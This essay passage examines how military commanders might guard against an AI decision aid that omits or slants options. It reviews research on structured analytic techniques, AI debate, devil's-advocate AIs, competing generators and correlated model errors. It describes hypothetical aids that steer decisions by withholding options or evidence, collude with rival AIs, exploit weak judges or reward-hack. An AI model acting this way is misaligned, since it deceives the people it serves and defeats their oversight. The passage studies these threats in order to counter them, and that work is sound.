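Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and then averaging across all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts. These corrections take seconds, but they are suitable only when the list of possibilities is complete. If the staff make their probabilities for "waiting for fuel" and "preparing to attack" add up to 100%, they assign zero probability to a decoy,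 which is missing from the list.

The tribe experiment used exact statistics, which intelligence analysts rarely have. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH with vaguer evidence on 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Participants judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using a background check and two informants of varying reliability. The cases had no right answers, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments were consistent. The ACH group did no better on any test than people who used no technique. Its answers to mirror-image cases differed slightly more, though this result was of borderline statistical significance.

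Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment with an intelligence scenario, in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In another experiment they cite, people using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and making the overlap more obvious increased the tendency. If a staff gets its evidence through one aid, and the aid turns a single intercepted message into five rows, the message can count five times against the same hypothesis.

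In a 2024 study by some of the same researchers, 161 university students and staff compared two hypotheses using evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Those shown the hypotheses as rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those shown them as columns (the standard ACH layout) or in plain text. In a second 2024 study, also by some of these researchers, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets used the standard layout without instructions to follow ACH. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% relied only on contrary evidence. A minority therefore showed the bias that ACH is meant to correct, and the majority would have discarded useful information if they had followed ACH's rule.

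*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the technique as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, though parts of it might help. Mandel co-wrote both the review and several of the experiments, so more tests by other teams would be useful.

All this research concerns judgments about evidence. In the tribe experiment, the instructions named every hypothesis and told the analysts that the man's answers were true, and nobody was trying to steer them. A self-interested aid could leave out a hypothesis, withhold evidence against the one it favours, or supply the ratings itself. Nothing in the ACH procedure would prevent this, and the experiments don't measure how well people using ACH would resist such steering.

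### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

The intelligence scholar Stephen Coulthart reached a more favourable conclusion in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that evaluated 12 techniques. From a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, he found moderate to strong support for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A 2023 review also found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but found no empirical support for ACH.

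Timing explains part of the disagreement. Coulthart wrote before the experiments of 2018 to 2020, and the earlier research on ACH was thin. Dhami and colleagues point out that one study had 24 participants, another had 27 junior engineers, and a third had nine groups of three students. Some studies had no suitable control group, or used control participants who already knew ACH. The results were also mixed. Artner and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no intelligence background.

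Reviewers define success differently. A technique can make people look at more contrary evidence without making their answers more accurate. Evidence that one part of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) works may not show that the whole method does. Coulthart found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than seeking evidence against a hypothesis, which is an argument against ACH's scoring rule. His experiment with 21 graduate students gave a similar result.

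Borg and Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, find that American teaching treats the techniques as separate tools, while European teaching puts them within a broader research method. They argue that researchers often overlook such differences, which distorts their findings about how well the techniques work. They favour using the techniques collaboratively and creatively, alongside critical thinking. Fixing the order of steps may make a technique less effective. In one experiment using a web application, people who had a flexible technique reasoned better than those who had a fixed-order technique or none.

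### The value of a written record

Many practitioners value the techniques for benefits that accuracy tests don't measure. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues, when analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that setting out an assessment's assumptions, indicators and alternative hypotheses helps a commander judge how robust it is.

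Such a record helps guard against omission because it shows exactly which hypotheses the staff compared. If it also notes who proposed each one, a reviewer can see whether they all came from the aid. The record is a less reliable guide to how the analysts reached their conclusion. In the tribe experiment, the final answers of nine of the 25 trained analysts did not match their own revised matrices. The researchers could make the same comparison for 16 untrained analysts, and all 16 were consistent. A reviewer can at least spot such a mismatch and ask about it, which is harder with an undocumented judgment.

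### Techniques that can lengthen the list

Brainstorming is the most direct way to add options, but it works less well as a group discussion. Studies have found that groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, even after the individuals' ideas are pooled and duplicates removed. Coulthart likewise found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity. Staff should therefore write down ideas separately before opening the aid's list, and then pool them. Every plan or explanation they add is one that the aid did not select, though more ideas do not guarantee a better one.

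In a key assumptions check, analysts identify what must be true for the current view to hold, then test each assumption. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper in which analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, they listed the evidence for and against it, noted gaps in the information, worked out what would follow if it were wrong, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. This helped them discuss a range of plausible outcomes.

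The same check could recover plan A in the earlier example, where the aid undervalued it because its map lacked a new bridge. An officer who writes "we can cross the river only at the bridges on this map" can ask the engineers whether that is true. But the staff have to write the assumptions themselves, because an aid asked to list its own may leave out the one that matters, either because it cannot detect the gap or because it is steering towards C.

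In a premortem, the staff imagine that the chosen plan has already failed and write down the reasons. Suppose they imagine that C failed because the enemy was watching the only road. This criticism of C lengthens the list of options only if someone then asks which plan would avoid the road. RAND's sample included a related "what if" exercise, in which several agencies supposed that a harmful event had happened and worked out what might have caused it, who might have carried it out and how. Artner and colleagues judged that the exercise gave strong warning of ways the event could come about, although it did not estimate how likely the event was.

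A small pilot study offers some evidence that structured analytic techniques widen analysis. Its reviewers read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014, 18 of which visibly used a structured technique. Those 18 generally covered a broader range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed current trends would continue. However, ten of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which produce several outcomes by design. The reviewers also knew which papers used a technique, and they did not test whether the additional outcomes were realistic or whether the analysis proved accurate.

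Considering more possibilities can also make forecasts worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. This suggests that a commander choosing a plan should use the techniques to find candidates, then compare them through a separate procedure with criteria and weights fixed beforehand.

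### Little evaluation and uneven use

The agencies had done little to find out whether the techniques worked. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in 2014 and found that none of their agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or how this affected quality. Agencies evaluated samples of finished reports, but did not look specifically at the techniques or assess accuracy. The controlled experiments since then provide some of the missing evidence for ACH, but much less for assumption checks and premortems, which bear more directly on omission.

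Almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts found the techniques too time-consuming, especially for reports with short deadlines. Supporters replied that using them early saves time in editing and coordination. But Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency and found no statistically significant relationship between time pressure and use of the techniques. Training and belief in the techniques' value did predict use. A third of the analysts said they never used them.

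Complaints about time may therefore partly reflect a lack of training or doubts about the benefits. But the survey doesn't show that the techniques are quick, and a sample of 80 could miss a modest effect of time pressure. Analysts with a report due also face a different kind of pressure from a commander with minutes to respond. The commander's staff would rarely have time for a full ACH matrix, but they could write down the assumptions behind their standard plans in advance and check only the doubtful ones when a decision is needed.

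## Does a second AI arguing the other side help?

Analysts with a deadline rarely have time to write out the case against a plan, but an AI can do it in seconds. A headquarters could therefore have a second AI argue against the aid and let the commander judge the argument. Researchers call this set-up debate, and usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

### How a debate works

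In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards only the winner, so each AI does best by exposing the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the aid overstates how much fuel a convoy of 1,024 trucks can carry for plan C. The commander can't check every truck, but the opponent can ask for separate totals for each half of the convoy. If the two totals add up to the false figure, at least one must be false too, and the opponent points to it. After ten halvings, the argument is about a single truck, which the commander can check. Irving and colleagues describe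 the same procedure for a disputed count of prime numbers.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that a judge who can only make quick checks could settle much harder problems by hearing two perfect debaters than by checking one AI's answer (in complexity theory, PSPACE instead of NP). The paper treats this as an analogy because the proof does not allow for human mistakes. In its only experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When debaters chose the six pixels it saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

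The political scientist Alexander George made an earlier case for setting advisers against each other in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), which examined American decisions about intervention and escalation abroad. He recommended that presidents make sure the whole range of interesting options has advocates, and compensate for differences in the advocates' resources. Under his proposal, an official who does not also advise on policy would manage the process, correct its malfunctions and, if necessary, bring in advocates from outside the organisation. Two AIs arguing for C and D would not meet his standard, because nobody would speak for A or B.

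### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

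Participants first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then had three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all running on GPT-4o, and could ask questions before giving a final answer. The consultant argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was wrong about half the time. The analysis covered 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant, which took about 11 minutes on average.

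| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The last two rows, which combine figures from the paper's detailed breakdown, show that the average change under consultancy is small because two large changes mostly cancel out. When people started with a correct answer, a consultant arguing for the wrong one talked them out of it in about half of the sessions. Debate's advantage was clearest among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, it was 4.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

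However, people did better with a truthful consultant than with a debate. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, the table implies that people will be correct in

83.9*q* + 37.4(1 − *q*)

per cent of cases. This exceeds debate's 70.1% once *q* is above about 0.7. For an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 79%, so adding an opponent would cost about nine points. The calculation assumes that people trust a reliable adviser no more than they trusted this one. It suggests that debate is most useful when the decision maker has little idea how often the aid is right, or suspects that its good record on routine cases won't carry over to important ones.

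### Human judges and AI judges

A busy headquarters might want a third AI to judge the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each of the 507 human participants saw only one of several set-ups.

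People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant, which was not a statistically significant change. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. Combining several people's separate answers, weighted by their confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. A headquarters that uses debate should therefore have several officers judge it independently and then vote.

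Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but this change was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven brought no reliable improvement.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had less to gain. The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. A judge close to the debaters' level may not need their help, and a much weaker one may be unable to evaluate their arguments. The researchers consider this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

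Earlier work fits the first part of the explanation. Carro and colleagues note that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but helped less consistently when everyone had the same information. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Like a red team, an opposing AI therefore needs access to the original reports as well as the aid's briefing.

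### AI devil's advocates in groups

Commanders usually discuss plans with their staff, so an AI might join the discussion as a devil's advocate. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data.

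The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and came in four versions. It challenged either the AI recommendation or the group's majority view, and it either asked questions only at the start or replied throughout. Only the version that challenged the AI recommendation and replied throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate.

None of the versions significantly reduced over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong recommendations. Accuracy improved mainly on the kinds of cases the model had trained on. On unfamiliar cases, where the model's advice was right only 37.5% of the time, the improvement was not reliable. This is a serious limitation for a safeguard, since people most need one in unfamiliar cases.

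Groups with a devil's advocate generally had longer discussions, but most measures of workload barely changed. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, perhaps because the constant argument was uncomfortable. If a headquarters chose between versions by asking officers which they liked, it might reject the one that helped most.

Arguing against advice can also make people reject good advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), a devil's advocate role reduced over-reliance but made people reject correct advice more often, whether the AI performed well or badly.

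Differences in rank can also limit the effect of an AI that argues the other side. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, after every eight messages, an AI posted a question challenging the emerging consensus. Juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, without a significant increase in workload. But across the experiment, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

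Another version also rephrased juniors' private objections and posted them as the AI's own. Juniors then felt less safe expressing disagreement, partly because they saw the group ignore their ideas. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to a challenge before the group decides. Their experiment had no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so it can't show whether challenges reduce over-reliance. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that seniors found an AI devil's advocate less useful over time, and suggests that too much challenge could overload a group.

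### An opponent that can name a new plan

In all these experiments, people chose from a fixed set of answers: true or false in Rahman's, two predictions in Chiang's, and three listed options in Lee's. The results are therefore relevant to slanted argument but provide little evidence about the omission of options.

If the aid recommends C and a second AI argues for D, the commander still has nothing better to pick, just as when a red team only criticises C. Mentioning A would not help the second AI's case, because A would beat D as well as C.

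If the second AI were instead rewarded for naming any plan that the commander prefers to C, it would have a reason to look beyond the list. But it could stop at B, which is only 15 points better than C, so the reward should grow with the size of the improvement. The second AI would then earn 35 points for naming A and 15 for naming B.

| Second AI's task | Plan it offers | Commander picks | Loss |
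|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for D | D | C | 35 |
| Name any plan better than C | A or B | A or B | 0 or 20 |
| Name the plan that improves most on C | A | A | 0 |

The 2018 proposal already allowed for this. In one of its examples, someone asks where to go on holiday and the first AI answers "Alaska". The judge can't tell from that answer alone whether a better destination exists, but the second AI can win by naming one. If the judge can compare any two destinations, the first AI can be sure of winning only by starting with the best. An aid trained this way would have a reason to put A on its list from the start. Experiments that assign both answers in advance remove that incentive.

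The debate can also test the new option. In the holiday example, the second AI proposes Bali, the first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A similar exchange could show whether the bridge needed for plan A is open.

The opponent would need to search for plans itself. A different model might be better than a copy of the aid, which could make the same errors. The opponent should also lose points for proposing impossible or inferior plans, or it could overwhelm the commander with alternatives. Someone other than the two AIs should judge how good each plan is, since an opponent rewarded for apparent improvements has a reason to exaggerate them.

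None of the experiments described above tested such an opponent. Elasky and colleagues used a critic that reviewed another AI's solution to a programming problem. In one mode, they instructed it to agree with a reasonable solution "even if they would have solved it differently", and it lost if it objected to a correct one. That rule makes sense for code that either works or doesn't, but a critic following it would approve C as a workable plan. Researchers could test this directly by removing the best option from a list, then giving some participants an opponent that defends a listed option and others an opponent that can propose anything. They would count how often each group recovers the missing option.

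### Can skill beat truth?

One objection to debate is that judges may reward the more persuasive debater instead of the more truthful one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, the researchers gave one side a persuasive style, such as greater length or more jargon. This was the true side in some debates and the false side in others.

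The style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whichever side was right. The researchers kept only styled debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. Speaking order mattered more, with people right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Officers judging a debate should therefore see it in different orders, as they should with a list of plans.

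Defenders of debate can reply that Liu and colleagues gave the style to only one side. If both debaters are equally skilled, their rhetorical advantages may cancel out, so that the evidence decides the outcome. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. But this reply depends on the debaters being evenly matched. If the aid is a much stronger model than its opponent, the commander has the problem George wanted presidents to correct.

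Another possible remedy is to help the judges. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that direct attention to the evidence and to each side's replies. They did not test one, and the people who focused on evidence may have been better judges to begin with. Only 30% of participants identified which side was using the style, so a general warning to watch for rhetoric may not be enough.

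Evidence from training is also mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task) than a standard method that trains models on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues also cite another 2026 experiment, in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

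### Arguments too long to refute

The halving method in the convoy example works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong. Suppose the aid defends C with 1,000 linked estimates that all look plausible, but one is badly wrong. The opponent may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to find the error. Checking 20 estimates at random would find it only 2% of the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which is also the title of a December 2020 post cited in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025).

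Theorists have tried to reduce the honest side's burden. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that under the original method, the honest debater could need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed rules under which the honest side can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, 50² is 2,500 steps, while 2⁵⁰ is about a quadrillion. Carro and colleagues also mention a later design, prover–estimator debate, intended to deal with obfuscated arguments. These mathematical results concern idealised debates, and a commander's judgments about risk may not divide into small steps that anyone can check.

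A commander can instead treat any argument that nobody has time to check as unproven. This would stop the aid from winning just because its argument is long, but it would also count against a good plan that needs a long justification. An opposing AI that can propose new plans doesn't always have to find the error to win. If the aid's 1,000 estimates make plan C look worth 85 instead of 55, the opposing AI can still win by proposing plan A, which is worth 90.

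## Do several competing generators widen the choice?

An AI rewarded for beating the aid's plan adds only one source of ideas. A headquarters could instead pool candidate options from several independently built systems, called generators. A good plan would then stay hidden only if every generator left it out.

Suppose the first aid lists C and D, as before, and the headquarters adds a second aid with different preferences:

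| Plan | Worth to the commander | Worth to the first aid | Worth to the second aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 55 | 100 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The second aid lists A because it favours that outcome. The commander picks A from the pooled list and loses nothing, although neither aid fully shares the commander's values. If the second aid had the same preferences as the first, it too would list C and D. The commander would still lose 35 points, and might feel reassured because two systems agreed.

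The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed organising advanced AI along these lines in his "open agency model". People set a goal, and diverse models draft plans for it. Other systems compare and criticise the drafts, and people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the plan in limited steps while further systems monitor them. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that both plans and acts. His model describes roles, so a very capable system can fill any of them.

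### When do rivals bring out the truth?

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) study a similar question about people who try to influence a decision by supplying facts that the decision maker can verify. These parties can stay silent but can't lie. If the decision maker knows which facts matter and what each party wants, competition may be unnecessary, because silence is informative. For example, a car seller who won't state the mileage is probably hiding a high one. If the decision maker lacks this knowledge, competition is not generally enough, though it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

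A commander facing an omission usually lacks this knowledge, since silence about plan A means nothing to someone who has never thought of A.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises an earlier result that the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known. For option lists, this means that some aid must prefer A to whatever the commander would otherwise pick, even if A is not its favourite. Suppose the second aid instead values D at 100, A at 50, B at 20 and C at 0. The commander prefers C to D, so listing D achieves nothing and the aid does best by listing A. But if the aid acts as though it were the only one, it lists D alone, and the commander picks C.

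Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition can reduce information. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the customers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only if the chance of success exceeds 50%. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works or reveal nothing.

| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
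|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25% each | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% each |

The percentages are shares of all customers. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal their information and sell more. The problem disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition never does worse than collusion if each party alone can supply any information that the parties could supply together.

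A headquarters should therefore let every generator propose and criticise any kind of plan. If one system covers only air operations and another only ground operations, neither can expose what the other has left out. The theory also assumes that nobody can hide useful information among useless messages, but an aid could give a real commander more plans than they can review.

### Competition between misaligned AI providers

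Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Their main condition is that some mix of the providers' values, with non-negative weights and optionally a constant, approximates the user's values. The two aids in the table meet this condition exactly. The commander's value for each plan equals the second aid's value plus half the first aid's value, minus 15. For plan A, this is 100 + 5 − 15 = 90.

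Under this condition, any change that helps the commander must also help at least one aid. If A replaces C, the first aid loses 90 points and the second gains 80. Half the first aid's change plus all of the second's is −45 + 80 = 35, which equals the commander's gain. The second aid therefore has a reason to offer A.

The theorem covers equilibria, meaning situations in which no provider can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If the mix is never off by more than *ε*, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. This version also requires that a provider be able to tell the user enough to identify the best action. The user doesn't need to know the weights. In one of the paper's examples, each drug company sponsors a medical AI that favours its own products. If all the relevant companies take part, the biases cancel out, so the average of the systems' values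 matches the doctor's.

Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixes exist by having a model score ethical scenarios and films using 100 versions of a prompt. The best weighted mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version's for the scenarios and more than 70% lower for the films. A simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so a commander should not assume that averaging the aids' scores will remove their biases.

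The aids also have to take account of each other. In the paper's counterexample, a judge tries a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores only for convictions and the defence attorney only for acquittals, and each scores more if the verdict is correct. Their scores add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly.

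Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the judge acquits. The judge's average score is 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without listening. Full information would give 2. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would gain by revealing who is guilty.

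A headquarters could tell each aid that rivals will also submit lists, without showing it those lists. But Collina and colleagues caution that their model is highly stylised. They assume the providers have reached an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute, and that the user knows how each system behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it reports.

A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users with different values. If providers can tailor their systems to each user, a related condition ensures that every user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. If each system must treat everyone alike, there can be an equilibrium in which users learn nothing. In the proof, each of two providers wants to inform one user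 but cares more about keeping another uninformed. Each provider reveals nothing because both users would receive any information it gave.

Personalisation is riskier with a single aid, because an aid that has information about a commander's values can omit options more precisely. In this theory, competition makes personalisation safe only when the condition on the providers' values holds.

### Would capable systems collude?

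These results apply to rivals that act separately, but the aids might do better by cooperating. Suppose the two aids in the table face a second decision with their values swapped, so that the first now favours A and the second favours C. If they compete, the commander picks A both times and each aid scores 110 in total. If both aids list only C and D each time, the commander picks C twice, each aid scores 120 in total, and the commander loses 35 points per decision.

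Critics of Drexler's proposal argue that very capable systems would find such bargains. The systems would not need similar goals, because almost any two sets of goals that are not exact opposites leave room for a deal. They might not need to exchange messages either, if they could predict each other's behaviour better than people could.

Drexler replies in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can make collusion difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Designers can instead use many different systems, restrict communication, give some of them opposing tasks, and use fixed models that treat each problem as new. If the two aids can't link their decisions, the second gives up 80 points on the first decision and gets nothing in return.

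Drexler's argument against expecting collusion applies well to omission, because a single aid that lists the missing option defeats the collusion. But a headquarters that buys two or three similar products and uses them every day would create several of the conditions that he says help collusion. Some people who find his argument convincing still expect two very capable systems to collude, as in a debate. Neither side has a proof that covers real AI systems, so a headquarters should not rely on rivalry alone when the stakes are high.

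### Shared mistakes

Aids can also leave out the same plan without colluding, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

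Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

A standard formula shows how much such correlation reduces the value of extra systems. If *k* forecasts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging them removes as much random error as averaging

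*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts.

| Number of systems | Effective number at *r* = 0.77 | Effective number at *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 | 5.0 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges. But the 0.77 figure may overstate the models' shared flaws, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. The models are also old by now.

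The formula is about averaging, but only one system has to list a missing plan for it to be found. The plan stays missing only when every system omits it, and correlations between pairs don't determine how often that happens. For example, if three systems each omit plan A half the time, and the omissions of any two are uncorrelated, all three could still omit it together anywhere from 0% to 25% of the time.

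Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this joint failure rate for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In one mathematics test, all 67 failed the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

### Do different models suggest different options?

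Correlated answers to test questions are only indirect evidence about lists of options, because a test question has one right answer and a list can include several plans. Two aids might both wrongly rank C first but still list the correct answer, A, second.

More direct evidence also shows a lot of overlap between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with identical passages. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompting for creativity could make individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions as a group still clustered around digital technology.

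Pooling options from several models widens the choice somewhat. Terwiesch and colleagues found that combining product ideas from different vendors' models increased their diversity. *DivAlgo* (2026) measured how many distinct approaches AI-written programs took to a problem, and found that pooling several models raised the diversity score from 4.32 to 6.69. But asking a single model for varied solutions raised it more, to 8.83. Pooling three models given the same request raised it only slightly further, to 9.53, at three times the cost.

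If an aid is flawed and habitually searches too narrowly, asking it for variety may be a better first step than buying another system. Asking for variety protects less against a self-interested aid, which can supply many different plans and still leave out A. A second generator is useful in that case because its preferences may differ.

### Getting useful variety

The evidence that buying models from different companies adds variety is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but on the test with 71 models the difference was only about two percentage points. On one set of tests, Chen found average error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that pairs of models with a shared training lineage were no more prone to shared errors than other pairs.

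Measured behaviour may be a better guide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two texts that compress well together share many patterns. On separate tests, the model pairs with the most different patterns had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed almost no such trend. The overall relationship was modest, so this method could help select candidate generators but could not show that they are independent.

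A headquarters could also test the whole pool of aids on past problems with a known good plan, and count how often all the aids miss that plan. Even if this never happened in 60 problems, the true rate could be almost 5%, and a self-interested aid might behave well only during the test.

Different models won't help if they all use the same faulty data, such as the map without the new bridge. At least one model should therefore use a separately compiled map or the engineers' own reports. The models can also have different tasks, such as minimising casualties, keeping forces in reserve or avoiding the use of the air force.

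Plans that people write without AI are another source of options, and their errors may be less correlated with the models' errors. But Spiro found hints that AI forecasts were biased on the same topics as human forecasts made before ChatGPT, though the comparison covered only five topics and the result was not quite statistically significant. Models also learn from human writing, so people and models may share some blind spots.

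### Who merges the lists?

If five aids each propose four plans, the pooled list contains up to 20, many near-duplicates. Whoever shortens that list is also a curator and can reintroduce the omissions that pooling was meant to prevent.

Voting is a poor way to shorten the merged list of plans. Suppose three decision aids submit two plans each. The first and third submit C and D, and the second submits A and D. If only the two plans submitted most often are kept, A drops out and the commander picks C.

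*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that majority voting can discard correct answers. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Even strong agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The number of aids that suggest a plan should therefore not decide whether the commander sees it.

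Software that tries to identify the best source may not do much better. Chen tested four programs that chose which model to trust on each question. The best program achieved only about 9% of the possible improvement over always using the top model, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. One of the four, a language model, chose the same model every time.

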